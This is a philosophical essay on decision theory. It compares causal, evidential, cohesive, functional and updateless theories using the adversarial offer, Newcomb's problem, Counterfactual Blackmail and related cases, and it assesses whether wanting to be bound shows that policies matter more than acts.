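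The same comparison favours declining the adversarial offer. Suppose that 1,000 causal buyers divide evenly between the boxes, and that whenever the seller is wrong about a buyer, she expected that buyer to choose the other box. She will then have expected 500 of them to buy B1. Of those, 375 do buy it and lose $1 each, while 125 buy B2 and gain $2 each. Together they lose $125, an average of $0.25 each. Anyone who declined when facing the same boxes would have lost nothing. The result is the same for the 500 whom she expected to buy B2.

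Some purchase would always have been better than declining, but that is a weak reason to buy. A person with two unlabelled pills, one that would cure his mild headache and one that would kill him, knows that taking one of them would be better than taking neither. He should still take neither, because he can't tell which is which.

The orthodox causal theorist therefore has to rely on what the individual buyer believes before he takes his own choice into account. Those beliefs make one of the boxes look like a bargain. But causal and evidential theorists disagreed from the start about whether he should act on those beliefs or on the evidence his choice gives him about the seller's prediction. Schwarz, who doesn't think the buyer should buy, admits that neither side can justify its way of comparing agents without begging the question.

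Meacham argues that results like the buyer's loss count against causal decision theory, and that its defenders can't dismiss them by appealing to binding. He doesn't claim to have refuted the theory, and he allows that some form of standard decision theory may still be the best available, since the alternatives also have counterintuitive consequences.

### The Yankees and the Red Sox

Causal theorists have another reason to hesitate before adopting the Binding Principle, which is that it would also rescue evidential decision theory. Meacham shows this with a case that Arntzenius devised to embarrass evidential theorists. The Yankees and the Red Sox are about to play a series of baseball games, and the Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each one. Before every game, a bettor has to choose one of two bets:

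| | Yankees win (90%) | Red Sox win (10%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on the Yankees | +$1 | −$2 | +$0.70 |
| Bet on the Red Sox | −$1 | +$2 | −$0.70 |

A perfect predictor tells an evidential theorist, just before she chooses her bet, whether she will win it. If she hears that she will win, she prefers the Red Sox, because a winning bet on them pays $2 instead of $1. If she hears that she will lose, she still prefers them, because a losing bet on them costs $1 instead of $2. She therefore bets on the Red Sox every time. Over ten games she can expect to win once and lose nine times, for a net loss of $7.

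A causal theorist ignores the announcements because her choice of bet can't affect who wins the game. She bets on the Yankees every time and can expect to finish $7 up. Arntzenius uses the case to answer the complaint that causal theorists end up poor in Newcomb's problem. He argues that the complaint is no reason to prefer evidential theory if evidential theorists predictably end up poor in other cases.

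Meacham points out that the Binding Principle would undo this answer. An evidential bettor who could bind herself would commit to the Yankees before the predictor spoke and finish $7 up, like the causal theorist. Only evidential bettors who can't bind themselves lose money, so the principle excuses their theory. But it doesn't excuse the causal theorist if Newcomb's predictor made her prediction before he was born, since binding can't help him. A causal theorist who adopts the principle to explain away the adversarial offer therefore loses one of his better replies to the older complaint.

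The weaker principle does not excuse either theory, because the bettor and the buyer can each avoid their loss without binding themselves. The bettor can avoid her $7 loss by following causal decision theory, and the buyer can avoid his loss by following evidential decision theory.

Arif Ahmed has defended the evidential bettor in another way. As Schwarz reports in *Why ain'cha rich?*, Ahmed thinks a theory is at fault only for losses the agent can foresee from her evidence when she chooses. Once the predictor has told the bettor that she will win, she can foresee that a bet on the Red Sox will win her $2 and a bet on the Yankees only $1. Schwarz objects that Ahmed calculates what is foreseeable using probabilities conditional on the act, which assumes the evidential theory he is defending.

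The bettor also has an excuse that the buyer lacks, because Arntzenius's rules force her to take one of the two bets. If she could sit out a game for free, she would do so whenever the predictor told her she was going to lose, and would bet only when she was certain to win.

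## Can a causal theory tell unbound agents to act as if bound?

A causal theorist who can't excuse the buyer's loss could change the theory instead. Oesterheld and Conitzer consider a modification they call policy-CDT, under which an agent should follow the policy it would earlier have bound itself to. A policy specifies what to do in each situation that may arise. The buyer would work out which contract he would have signed and act as if he had signed it.

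On Saturday, before the seller studied him, the buyer would have signed a promise to decline. He can now decline as if he had signed it, without paying to be bound. But a defender of causal decision theory has to explain why the buyer should consider what he would have signed then.

### Four policies in the opt-out case

In the opt-out case, the seller offers on Monday to cancel Tuesday's offer for $0.20. The buyer has four policies. He can pay, or he can refuse to pay and then buy B1, buy B2 or buy nothing. The seller filled the boxes on Sunday, so these are the results:

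| Policy | Seller expected B1 | Seller expected B2 | Seller expected no purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opt out | −$0.20 | −$0.20 | −$0.20 |
| Refuse, buy B1 | −$1 | +$2 | +$2 |
| Refuse, buy B2 | +$2 | −$1 | +$2 |
| Refuse, buy nothing | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Buying nothing is $0.20 better than opting out in every column, so a policy-CDT agent never pays to opt out. An orthodox causal theorist does pay, because he expects that he would otherwise buy a box on Tuesday and lose more. The policy-CDT agent doesn't need to forecast Tuesday's act, because he chooses it on Monday as part of his policy.

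This rules out opting out, but not buying a box. If he ranks the policies on Monday by their effects, he treats the contents of the boxes as fixed, and one of the two purchases looks worth at least $0.50. So he refuses to opt out and then buys a box, which replaces a certain loss of $0.20 with an average loss of $0.25. That might satisfy a causal theorist who only wanted to avoid the Dutch book, but it makes the buyer slightly poorer on average.

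In the original offer, the buyer makes only one decision, after the prediction. Oesterheld and Conitzer say that policy-CDT makes no difference there. The buyer has no earlier decision at which he could choose a policy, so his policies are just his three acts, and he ranks them as an orthodox causal theorist would. He therefore buys a box and loses $0.25 on average.

### A peppermint on Thursday

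One could try to save the buyer by evaluating the choice from a standpoint before the prediction. Oesterheld and Conitzer show that the results can be arbitrary if that standpoint depends on which decisions the agent has faced.

In their example, an agent decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint. On Friday a predictor observes the agent, perhaps with a brain scanner, and bases its prediction only on those observations. On Saturday the agent faces Newcomb's problem. On Thursday the agent thinks it unlikely that any of this will happen.

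Suppose policy-CDT means following the policy that a causal agent would have committed itself to just before the first decision in the case. When the agent is offered the peppermint, the first decision is on Thursday. A commitment made then could still affect the prediction, so the agent should take one box on Saturday. Without the offer, the first decision is on Saturday, when it is too late to affect the prediction, so the agent should take both boxes. If the predictor is right nine times in ten, just being offered a peppermint therefore increases the agent's average winnings by $799,000.

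The adversarial offer gives the same kind of result. A buyer who chose between tea and coffee on Saturday should decline on Tuesday, while one who had no such choice should buy a box for a dollar.

Policy-CDT violates what the philosopher Edward McClennen called separability, the condition that what an agent should do now doesn't depend on the decisions it faced before. Anyone who wants unbound agents to act as if bound will probably have to give up separability in some form. The peppermint case is embarrassing because the earlier decision has nothing to do with the later one.

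The case also depends on when it starts. Anyone who meets Newcomb's predictor on Saturday has made thousands of small decisions before Friday, and a theory that counts only some of them needs a reason for excluding the rest. If it counts them all, it has to evaluate the agent's choices from the start of the agent's life.

### Starting from the agent's first beliefs

In Meacham's cohesive decision theory, an agent uses the credences (degrees of belief) and utilities it began with to rank what Meacham calls comprehensive strategies. A comprehensive strategy assigns an act to every decision problem the agent could face, where a decision problem consists of the agent's current credences and utilities and the acts available. The agent then performs the act that the best strategy prescribes for its present problem.

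In symbols, the cohesive expected utility of a comprehensive strategy CS is

CoEU(CS) = Σᵢ ic(wᵢ : CS) · iu(wᵢ).

Each wᵢ is a way the world might turn out, and iu(wᵢ) is the utility the agent initially gave it. The term ic(wᵢ : CS) is the agent's initial credence in wᵢ on the supposition that the agent follows CS. The formula multiplies the two for each possible world and adds the results. The colon leaves open the kind of supposition. An evidential theorist reads it as a conditional probability, while a causal theorist asks how likely wᵢ would be if the agent were made to follow CS.

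The agent can still use what it has learned. A strategy can include taking an umbrella when one believes it will rain, so current beliefs affect the act but not the ranking of strategies. Meacham also offers a version for agents who are unsure what their initial credences were. It averages over the initial credences they might have had and uses current utilities instead of initial ones.

The buyer can apply the causal version to the adversarial offer from two starting points. In the first, his initial credences date from before the seller gathered any information about him, so his strategy can influence her prediction. If his strategy is to buy B1, she will probably predict this and leave B1 empty, which makes the strategy worth −$0.25.

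Now suppose the seller's evidence was already fixed, perhaps because she works from the buyer's DNA. No strategy can affect what is in the boxes, so he has to rely on his initial credences about her prediction. Let these be 0.6 that she expected him to buy B1, 0.3 that she expected him to buy B2 and 0.1 that she expected him to buy neither.

| Strategy for the offer | Initial credences before her evidence | Initial credences after her evidence |
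|---|---|---|
| Buy B1 | −$0.25 | +$0.20 |
| Buy B2 | −$0.25 | +$1.10 |
| Decline | $0 | $0 |

He declines from the earlier starting point and buys B2 from the later one. With other credences he might prefer B1, but one of the boxes is always worth at least $0.50 from the later starting point.

The earlier starting point gives the defender everything he wanted from binding. The buyer declines the offer for free, even if he first hears of it on Tuesday. Starting earlier also solves the peppermint problem, because his initial credences come before Thursday whether or not anyone offers him a sweet.

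### When is the beginning?

Meacham considers several meanings for "initial credences". He prefers the credences the agent ought to have with no evidence, which philosophers call ur-priors. A related suggestion is to use the initial credences of an ideal person in the agent's situation. He finds it arbitrary to use the first credences the agent ever had, since one could just as well pick the last.

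Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, argues that the causal version faces a serious problem because an agent with no evidence doesn't know what day it is. If a Newcomb predictor makes her prediction at noon on July 1, 2017, the best strategy depends on whether the agent is before or after that moment. It is hard to say what probability an agent with no evidence should give to each.

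In Newcomb's problem, the agent can be very unsure whether it is located before the prediction and still take one box. Greene calculates that, against a nearly perfect predictor, one-boxing is the better strategy unless the probability of being located before the prediction is below about 0.001.

Declining the adversarial offer requires much more confidence. A buyer who follows the cohesive theory declines only if he is at least two thirds sure that his starting point comes before the seller's evidence. The threshold is the same for a buyer who doesn't know whether the seller has already studied him. She can raise it by offering a larger prize. With a $3.90 prize and 75% accuracy, the threshold is about 97%.

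Greene would set aside predictions made before an agent's birth. An agent's decision theory can't affect such a prediction, so in Greene's view these cases test whatever produced the agent and provide little evidence about whether its decisions are rational. This argument is less convincing for the adversarial offer, where declining saves the buyer $0.25 however old the seller's evidence is.

A more basic objection is that the buyer should act on his current beliefs, whatever he believed at the start. Meacham replies that this begs the question if "should" means maximising expected utility by one's current credences, since that is the rule in dispute. He would judge a decision rule by whether its recommendations are intuitively correct, and he admits that his own theory sometimes fails this test. Under it, an alcoholic who would enjoy a bar's atmosphere should go even if she expects to give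 in and drink, because the best strategy is to go and not drink. Likewise, the theory would imply that a buyer should refuse the $0.20 opt-out even if he expected to lose his nerve on Tuesday and buy a box.

### What choosing policies adds

Everitt and colleagues prove that, in their model, a causal agent reaches the same verdicts whether it evaluates acts or policies. Let h be the agent's history so far, π its policy, e its next observation and m the last step of its life. The result is that

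P(e | h, do(π from now until m)) = P(e | h, do(the act π prescribes now)).

The word "do" marks an outside intervention. The probability of the next observation depends on the hidden state of the world and on what the agent does now. Setting later acts by intervention gives the agent no information about the hidden state, so the plan for those acts doesn't change that probability. The same holds at every later step, so the two methods assign every policy the same value.

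The result holds for an agent that has a finite lifetime, doesn't randomise, and has a model of its environment, which the proof assumes is accurate. The environment contains a state that the agent can't see directly. Most importantly, the interventions set the agent's acts, both present and future.

Evidential agents are different, because a plan for later can be evidence about the world now. Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that may have a parasite that makes its hosts more likely to pet kittens. Before it knows whether it will meet a kitten, the agent can see a doctor for a sure cure, at a loss of 4 units of utility. If it treats only its next act as evidence, it values skipping the doctor at about −4.3, so it sees the doctor. If it treats its whole policy as evidence, its plan not to pet any kitten suggests that it is healthy. It then values skipping the doctor at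 about −3.5, so it doesn't go.

The equivalence doesn't cover the orthodox buyer on Monday, because he treats Tuesday's purchase as something to forecast. Moving to policies stops him paying $0.20 to cancel the offer, but he still buys a box. In the cohesive theory, the strategies and the formula were the same from both standpoints, and he declined only from the earlier one, so the earlier standpoint saves him the $0.25.

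Choosing policies doesn't make a causal agent's choice stable either. In Neal's Newcomb insurance case, the agent chooses boxes and also bets on whether the prediction was right. An agent comparing whole strategies may lean towards taking one box, but it then becomes more confident that the predictor expected this, so taking both boxes and betting against the predictor starts to look better. Similarly, if the buyer in the adversarial offer leans towards a policy of buying nothing on Monday, buying starts to look better.

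### The policy as a cause

If a causal agent thinks that only its acts have effects, planning before the prediction isn't enough to make it act as if bound. In the contract case from Everitt and colleagues, the agent plans before the prediction, but without the contract it would still plan to take both boxes, because in the model signing the contract affects the prediction and merely planning to take one box doesn't. To get the benefits of a contract without signing one, a causal agent has to treat having a certain policy as one of the causes of the prediction.

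Everitt later helped develop a model that does this, in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023). The model adds a variable for the rule that produces the agent's decision, and the prediction depends on that rule. Intervening on the rule changes both the decision and the prediction, while intervening on the decision alone leaves the prediction unchanged.

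They use the name "updateless CDT" for a causal theory in which the agent chooses the rule, and say that others have discussed it as policy-CDT. It differs slightly from the theory that Oesterheld and Conitzer describe. An agent following updateless CDT takes one box in Newcomb's problem even if it faces no earlier decision, and by the same reasoning it would decline the original adversarial offer. It still defects against an identical copy of itself in a prisoner's dilemma, where an agent following functional decision theory would cooperate.

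MacDermott and colleagues also explain how someone could estimate the numbers that each theory needs. To evaluate acts, an experimenter would assign them to buyers at random in a way the seller couldn't have foreseen. If the seller had expected half the buyers to choose B1 and half to choose B2, buyers told to buy B1 would find $3 half the time and gain $0.50 on average. To evaluate rules, the experimenter would assign them before the seller studied anyone. The seller would then usually foresee the choice of buyers whose rule was to buy B1, and those buyers would lose $0.25 on average.

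Both experiments measure causal effects. Greene argues that the dispute over Newcomb's problem is about which experiment matters, the one that varies acts or the one that varies decision theories. On that view, a causal theorist can recommend one-boxing without adopting the evidential theorist's probabilities. But by Tuesday the buyer can no longer take part in the second experiment, because the seller has already read his old rule before he can choose a new one.

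How much a rule matters depends on how strongly it affects the prediction. Sjölander considers a policymaker who could impose one decision theory on a whole population facing Newcomb's problem. Let Δ be the increase in the probability of a two-boxing prediction when the policymaker imposes causal instead of evidential decision theory. Causal decision theory makes people richer on average if Δ is less than the small prize divided by the large one, which is 0.001 with the usual prizes. If the predictor relies only on facts that a newly imposed theory doesn't change, such as age and education, Δ is zero and the population does better with causal decision theory.

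### Plans the buyer actually made

Some philosophers avoid the question of how far back to go by considering only plans the agent has actually made. As Greene restates David Gauthier's proposal, an agent should do something now if following a plan that included it once maximised expected utility. This doesn't specify when to evaluate the plan. In Newcomb's problem, the best plan before the prediction is to take one box, but afterwards it is to take both.

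McClennen's theory of resolute choice does specify a time. When a resolute agent sees that a plan is best, the agent resolves to follow it, and later acts on that resolution because it was best when the agent made it. Greene compares this to dropping an anchor in time.

If the buyer hears about the adversarial offer on Saturday, he can resolve to decline and then decline on Tuesday without a contract. If he first hears about it on Monday, a causal ranking of his plans favours buying a box, so he resolves to buy one. If he first hears about it on Tuesday, he has no resolution to keep, and resolute choice recommends the same action as orthodox causal decision theory. People usually don't know about Newcomb's problem in advance either, so resolute choice recommends taking both boxes.

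Resolute choice handles the peppermint better than policy-CDT does. An agent who gave no thought to predictors on Thursday made no resolution about them, so the peppermint changes nothing. But without a resolution, the agent takes both boxes. Meacham's theory requires no foresight or earlier commitment, because it depends only on what the agent would have chosen.

An actual plan can also impose requirements that a hypothetical one doesn't. Meacham's theory permits Eve to stop accepting pieces of Satan's apple at some point but doesn't require it. If she has planned to stop after ten pieces, theories like McClennen's require her to stop then.

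### Two people with one policy

Resolute choice and policy-CDT both assume that the same person makes the plan and carries it out. But in the case of the married couple with the shared bank account, the wife decides whether to opt out and her husband decides whether to buy. Oesterheld and Conitzer say it is unclear what policy-CDT should recommend to them.

If the husband and wife each choose a policy only for their own decisions, the Dutch book returns. The husband decides only after the prediction, so he buys a box. His wife foresees this and pays $0.20 to prevent it. If they choose a joint policy instead, they have the same four options as the single buyer, and opting out is again worse than refusing to opt out and buying nothing.

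The joint policy seems more sensible, but a theory that recommends it needs a criterion for when two people should count as one agent. A shared bank account can't be essential, because two people could want the same things without sharing an account. And if shared goals and beliefs are enough, the theory is no longer about what a single agent would have bound itself to do.

Meacham sketches a "global" version of his theory that would cover such cases. It assigns a strategy to every possible agent at once and ranks these assignments by the credences that anyone ought to have without evidence. This assumes, controversially, that those credences are the same for everyone. The global version would stop the wife from paying, but whether it would stop her husband from buying still depends on whether the standpoint comes before or after the seller's evidence.

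### A predictor that reads the policy

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (May 2026), Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues built a computer agent and tested it against a predictor that responds to the agent's policy. The agent follows infra-Bayesianism, an approach for agents whose models of the world may all be wrong. When it has no grounds for assigning probabilities to its hypotheses, it judges each policy by its expected result under the worst of them.

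In their version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box holds $1, and the opaque box holds $10 if the predictor expects the agent to take it alone. The agent's policy is a probability p of taking one box. A predictor with accuracy α reads the policy and predicts one-boxing with probability

p(2α − 1) + (1 − α).

A perfect predictor therefore predicts one-boxing as often as the agent does it, while a predictor with 50% accuracy makes predictions that don't depend on the agent's policy. The agent's average winnings are $10 times the probability that the predictor predicts one-boxing, plus $1 times the probability that the agent takes both boxes. Switching from always two-boxing to always one-boxing raises the average by 20α − 11 dollars, where α is the predictor's accuracy, so one-boxing is better when the accuracy is above 55%. At 75%, one-boxing earns an average of $7.50, compared with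 $3.50 for two-boxing.

Aryal and colleagues varied the predictor's accuracy from 50% to 100% and averaged the results over 1,000 episodes. The agent consistently chose the best policy, taking both boxes when accuracy was below 55% and one box when it was above. They contrast this agent with a causal agent, which would always take both boxes.

This shows that a working program can choose well by ranking policies when it has information about how the predictor responds to them. It is weaker evidence about infra-Bayesianism itself, because the researchers gave the agent the full payoff table and the predictor's accuracy. The agent therefore had nothing to learn and little use for a worst-case rule, and an ordinary expected-value calculation over policies would have given the same answers.

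The result is also less of a problem for causal decision theory than the contrast suggests. In each round, the agent selects a policy and draws an act from it. The program passes both to the simulated environment, which bases the prediction on the policy, so choosing the policy helps cause the prediction. A causal agent that could choose a policy for the predictor to read would also take one box, for the same reason that the buyer would sign a contract on Saturday.

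The agent handles only single-step decisions so far, so it can't face the peppermint or opt-out cases. To test an unbound agent, the researchers would have to let it choose again after the predictor had read its policy. An orthodox causal agent would then switch to taking both boxes, but one that followed the cohesive theory from an early enough starting point would not.

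## Does wanting to be bound concede that policies matter more than acts?

A causal buyer will pay up to $0.25 on Saturday to be bound to decline the seller's boxes, but if nobody binds him, he buys one on Tuesday. Critics see his willingness to pay as an admission that the causal theory will lead him to choose badly. They think he should follow the policy he would have bound himself to, whether or not he signed a contract. Functional and updateless decision theory both recommend declining, so an agent who follows either doesn't need a contract.

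### Declining without a contract

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, treat a decision as the output of a mathematical function that takes an agent's beliefs and goals and returns an act. They argue that the agent should choose the output with the best results, counting results wherever something computes the function or models it accurately. Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, defend the same theory in a philosophy journal.

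Two working calculators on opposite sides of the world will both show 7,336 for 6,288 + 1,048, although neither affects the other. Yudkowsky and Soares say that both displays "subjunctively depend" on the same function, meaning that if the function gave a different answer, both displays would show it. They think an agent's choice and a good predictor's model of that agent are related in the same way.

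Suppose the seller predicts the buyer by working through a model of his reasoning. When a causal buyer considers buying B1, he holds her prediction fixed. A functional buyer imagines his reasoning leading to buying B1 both in his own head and in her model. B1 would then probably be empty, so buying it is worth −$0.25. B2 is worth the same and declining is worth $0, so he declines, even if he first heard of the boxes that morning.

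An evidential buyer gets the same figures, but he would use any correlation between his choice and the contents of the boxes, whereas a functional buyer uses only correlations that arise because something computes or models his decision. Yudkowsky and Soares, for example, say that a functional agent should smoke in their version of the smoking case, because a lesion doesn't model anyone's reasoning.

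A functional buyer might therefore accept the adversarial offer if the seller predicted him in a cruder way. Suppose she is right three times in four only because people of his age and birthplace tend to pick the same box. Her prediction would then be like the lesion, so he would hold it fixed, and one of the boxes would look worth at least $0.50. If she models his reasoning perfectly in a fraction s of cases and relies on such facts in the rest, the better box is worth at least

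1.5(1 − s) − 1

dollars to him. He is therefore sure to buy if s is below one third.

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, as a combination of two ideas. The agent chooses a policy before taking its observations into account, and it evaluates the policy by supposing that its decision algorithm gives a different output wherever it runs. In the adversarial offer, the boxes are closed, so the buyer sees nothing that depends on the prediction. The second idea alone is enough to make him decline.

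Ignoring observations matters when an agent can see what the predictor did. MacDermott and colleagues show that an agent who wants to act as it would ideally have precommitted has to both choose its decision rule instead of its decision and stop conditioning on what it has observed.

Functional decision theory has a serious unsolved problem. If the buyer's decision function returns "decline", then supposing that it returns "buy B1" is like supposing that 6,288 + 1,048 is not 7,336. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, objects that anything follows from a mathematical falsehood, including both that B1 is empty and that it is full. He asks why the agent shouldn't instead suppose that it is the kind of agent that buys, which is false but possible. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that they have no satisfactory account of such suppositions and call this their theory's main drawback compared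 with the causal theory. They consider the problem technical, since mathematicians comfortably reason about claims that may turn out to be impossible.

### Blackmail and the argument from precommitment

Soares and Fallenstein's main case against the causal theory is Counterfactual Blackmail. An artificial agent has grown rich on the stock market. An honest researcher obtains its source code, which is enough to predict it perfectly. The researcher then writes a virus that would crash the market and cost the agent and the researcher at least $150 million each. Once deployed, the virus lies dormant for a day, and only a payment of $100 million from the agent will stop it. The cautious researcher will deploy it only if quite sure that the agent will pay.

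Once the researcher has deployed the virus, a causal agent pays $100 million to avoid losing at least $150 million. The researcher deploys the virus because they foresee this payment, so an agent that would refuse to pay never receives the demand.

A causal agent that knows someone is about to steal its code should therefore pay to be bound to refuse blackmail. If it is sure it will otherwise be blackmailed, binding is worth up to $100 million to it. But if the researcher copied the code before the agent had a chance to modify itself, Soares and Fallenstein calculate that the agent might instead pay $49 million to avoid a modification that would make it refuse.

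Yudkowsky and Soares describe a similar case with smaller sums, in which a blackmailer demands $1,000 to stop a program from publishing a secret that would cost the agent $1,000,000. Causal and evidential agents both pay once the program is running. A functional agent refuses if the blackmailer predicts responses accurately enough. If the blackmailer has a 0.09% chance of mistakenly blackmailing an agent who would refuse, that agent loses $900 on average, while an agent who would pay always loses $1,000. If the error rate is above 0.1%, paying is cheaper, so the functional agent pays.

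Brian Skyrms pointed out in 1982 that choosing a procedure for making decisions is itself a decision problem, so one can apply a decision theory to that choice and see whether it recommends itself. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that causal decision theory often doesn't. For example, if an agent is about to face a copy of itself in a prisoner's dilemma, causal decision theory recommends that the agent rewrite itself before the copying so that it will cooperate. Once the copy exists, the theory recommends defecting. The agent's preferences are the same at both times, but its view of what would happen if it acted differently has changed.

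Yudkowsky and Soares use such cases to argue for functional decision theory. If it is rational to precommit to something, they say, it should also be rational to behave predictably as though one had. Applied to the buyer, the argument can be set out like this:

1. Before the prediction, the causal buyer ranks declining above buying, and he would pay to be held to it.
2. By Tuesday, his values have not changed and he has learned nothing that he didn't foresee.
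3. A rule is defective if someone who follows it would pay to have it overridden, although he expects no change in his values and no unforeseen information.
4. The causal rule is therefore defective, and an unbound buyer should decline because declining belongs to the best policy.

The conclusion goes further than the premises allow. At most, they show that something is wrong with the causal rule, and the buyer could fix that without considering policies. He would also decline if he followed evidential decision theory, which evaluates single acts. Ranking policies is not enough by itself, since Everitt and colleagues proved that their causal agent reaches the same verdicts whether it evaluates policies or acts. To show that policies matter more than acts, a critic needs cases like Counterfactual Blackmail, where evidential agents also do badly.

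### One rule, different options

Causal theorists agree that the buyer ranks declining first on Saturday, but they say he is choosing between different options then. The agent follows the same rule throughout, which is to choose the available act with the best effects. The causal theory also advises committing early in Newcomb's problem, while a commitment can still affect the prediction. Oesterheld and Conitzer cite James Joyce's *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* (1999) and R. E. Barnes's *Rationality, Dispositions, and the Newcomb Paradox* (1997) for this advice.

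Yudkowsky had earlier tried to use this reply against the causal theorist. He imagined offering a causal agent two binding contracts, one to take a single box in Newcomb's problem and one to give up smoking in the lesion case. The agent would eagerly accept the first and reject the second. Yudkowsky concluded that the two problems must differ in a way that matters to decisions, although causal theorists treat taking one box and giving up smoking as the same mistake. A causal theorist can agree that the problems differ, but only before the prediction, when a contract can still influence the predictor.

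The reply works less well for the adversarial offer. The prediction explains why the buyer starts to find being bound to buy a box attractive after Sunday, when he can no longer help cause the box to be empty. But it can't explain why he would still pay $0.20 on Monday to cancel Tuesday's offer.

The causal theorist can also accept that the buyer's values stay the same and that he learns nothing he didn't expect. People often have reason to act differently just because they can no longer affect an outcome. A student might pay a courier to deliver an application before Friday's deadline but not after it. Once the deadline passes, she still wants the place as much as before, and she always knew that Friday would pass.

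Yudkowsky and Soares themselves quote Joyce's view that decision theories disagree "about the epistemic perspective from which actions are to be evaluated", not about what is valuable. On that view, the buyer can value money the same way all week and still evaluate a purchase differently once he faces the choice.

The courier is a good comparison for Newcomb's problem, where an agent who takes one box after the prediction is too late to put the million there. It doesn't fit the adversarial offer well, because the main benefit of being bound to decline is that the buyer keeps his dollar, and he can still keep it on Tuesday by declining.

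### Must a good rule recommend itself?

The most controversial premise is that a rule is defective if its followers would pay to have it overridden. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, Joyce and the philosopher Simon Burgess accept that a causal agent should want to change how it decides, and consider this inconsistency over time rational. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer to reserve the word "rational" for procedures recommended by the correct theory. They think that if a theory implies agents should abandon it as soon as possible, it has the merit of revealing its own flaws but is a poor candidate for the correct theory.

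Schwarz's essay on binding gives a reason to resist that conclusion. A bound agent only carries out a plan, so Schwarz thinks a rational agent might end up taking one box in Newcomb's problem, although nobody can rationally decide to. Wanting to be made to do something is therefore different from judging that it would be a good choice. A patient who pays for an anaesthetic wants to lie still during the operation, but he doesn't then decide to lie still.

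Schwarz also describes a case, Newcomb's Revenge, in which functional agents do badly. The boxes look the same as in Newcomb's problem, but a demon has put the million in the opaque box only if she concluded that the agent would take both boxes in the original problem. Everyone should take both boxes in Newcomb's Revenge. If the demon is right, those who would take one box in the original problem get $1,000 and those who would take both get $1,001,000.

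A functional agent who expected to face Newcomb's Revenge, and never the original problem, should pay almost $1,000,000 in advance to become someone who would take both boxes in the original. If wanting to be bound shows that an agent's rule is defective, then the functional agent's rule is defective too. An updateless agent that chose one policy for every situation wouldn't have to pay, because it could plan to take both boxes in either problem. But what it should do in Newcomb's problem would then depend on which problem it was more likely to face.

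Yudkowsky and Soares would say that Newcomb's Revenge is unfair. They claim only that their theory appears to do best in fair problems, where the agent has accurate beliefs and the outcome depends only on its behaviour in that problem. They grant that someone can always design one problem that punishes agents for behaving rationally in another. Schwarz doesn't see why his demon is any less fair than Newcomb's, since each rewards people for a disposition. One reader of his essay replies that in everyday life people often reward those they judge trustworthy, whereas demons like Schwarz's are rare.

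Restricting the premise to fair problems doesn't help the causal buyer, because the adversarial offer is fair by Yudkowsky and Soares's standard. The seller responds only to her prediction of what he will do with her two boxes, not to his decision theory or to what he would do in any other case.

### Evidential theorists also pay to commit

Causal theorists can point out that their main rivals, evidential decision theorists, have the same problem when both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent. In Gary Drescher's version, the predictor puts $1,000,000 in one box only if she expects the agent to leave the $1,000 in the other after seeing that both are full. An evidential agent who sees the million takes both boxes, since his choice is no longer evidence about whether it is there.

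An evidential agent who would take both boxes after seeing their contents would pay, before looking, to be bound to take only one. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, an agent who is bound to take one box can expect about $990,000, while one who will take both can expect $11,000. The evidential agent should therefore pay up to about $979,000 to be bound. A causal agent should pay up to the same amount, but only before the prediction is made.

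| | Before the prediction | After it, before looking | On seeing the million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal agent | Pays to be bound | Doesn't pay | Takes both boxes |
| Evidential agent | Pays to be bound | Pays to be bound | Takes both boxes |
| Functional or updateless agent | Has no need to pay | Has no need to pay | Takes one box |

Oesterheld and Conitzer say that it would be hypocritical for evidential theorists to criticise causal agents for changing their minds in Newcomb's problem. An evidential agent changes its mind after seeing inside the boxes, much as a causal agent does after the prediction is made. But this parallel does not answer functional decision theorists, who think both theories are wrong for the same reason.

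Yudkowsky and Soares try to make taking one transparent box seem less strange by comparing it with a case from Derek Parfit. A driver finds an agent dying in the desert and offers a lift to the city in return for $1,000, which the agent can pay only on arrival. The driver can't enforce the deal, but she detects lies with 99% accuracy. Causal and evidential agents both know they wouldn't pay once safe, so they can't honestly promise to, and she leaves them behind. A functional agent would pay, so the driver takes it to the city.

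In both the driver case and the transparent-box case, the agent gets something worth $1,000,000 only if a predictor expects it to give up $1,000 afterwards. Many people nevertheless think that one should pay the driver but take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares attribute this to how the cases are described, and don't trust intuitions that vary so easily. They also note that cheating the driver means betraying someone who saved your life. That could explain why people would pay her, but it doesn't support the policy-level view, since someone who values keeping promises at more than $1,000 can pay on causal grounds.

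### What a causal theorist can grant

The dispute involves three claims that are easy to confuse:

- Binding oneself to decline is worth paying for if one does it early enough.
- A disposition to decline is worth having.
- Declining is rational for a buyer who is not bound.

A causal theorist can accept the claims about binding and the disposition but still reject the claim about the unbound buyer. Binding and acquiring a disposition are things the buyer might do on Saturday, and a causal theorist can count the effects of both, but declining on Tuesday is a different act with different effects.

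In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz defends this distinction with a blackmail case. Suppose you can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, and you will never face a similar threat again. Schwarz thinks you should obviously pay. A functional decision theorist tells you to refuse because people who refuse are less likely to be blackmailed. Schwarz replies that you are already being blackmailed, so "not being blackmailed isn't on the table". He admits that he can't prove this from premises his opponents would accept, and adds that they can't prove their view either.

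He does think it makes sense to ask which decision rule an engineer should build into an agent to get the best results over its lifetime. But the answer depends on the agent's surroundings, and an engineer wouldn't choose functional decision theory if someone were going to punish agents for using it. An engineer could also build a causal agent that cares about more than money. An agent with enough pride would refuse to pay a blackmailer, and a buyer for whom being outwitted was worse than losing $2 would decline the adversarial offer.

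Schwarz adds that functional decision theory isn't simply a way of choosing useful dispositions, because an agent who follows it also considers what following it would have led other people to do. He imagines a man who knows that having children would make him miserable, but who has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If following the theory meant not having children, the man might well not exist, and he greatly values existing. Under the theory, he should therefore have children and be miserable. A causal agent in his place would remain childless and have a much better life.

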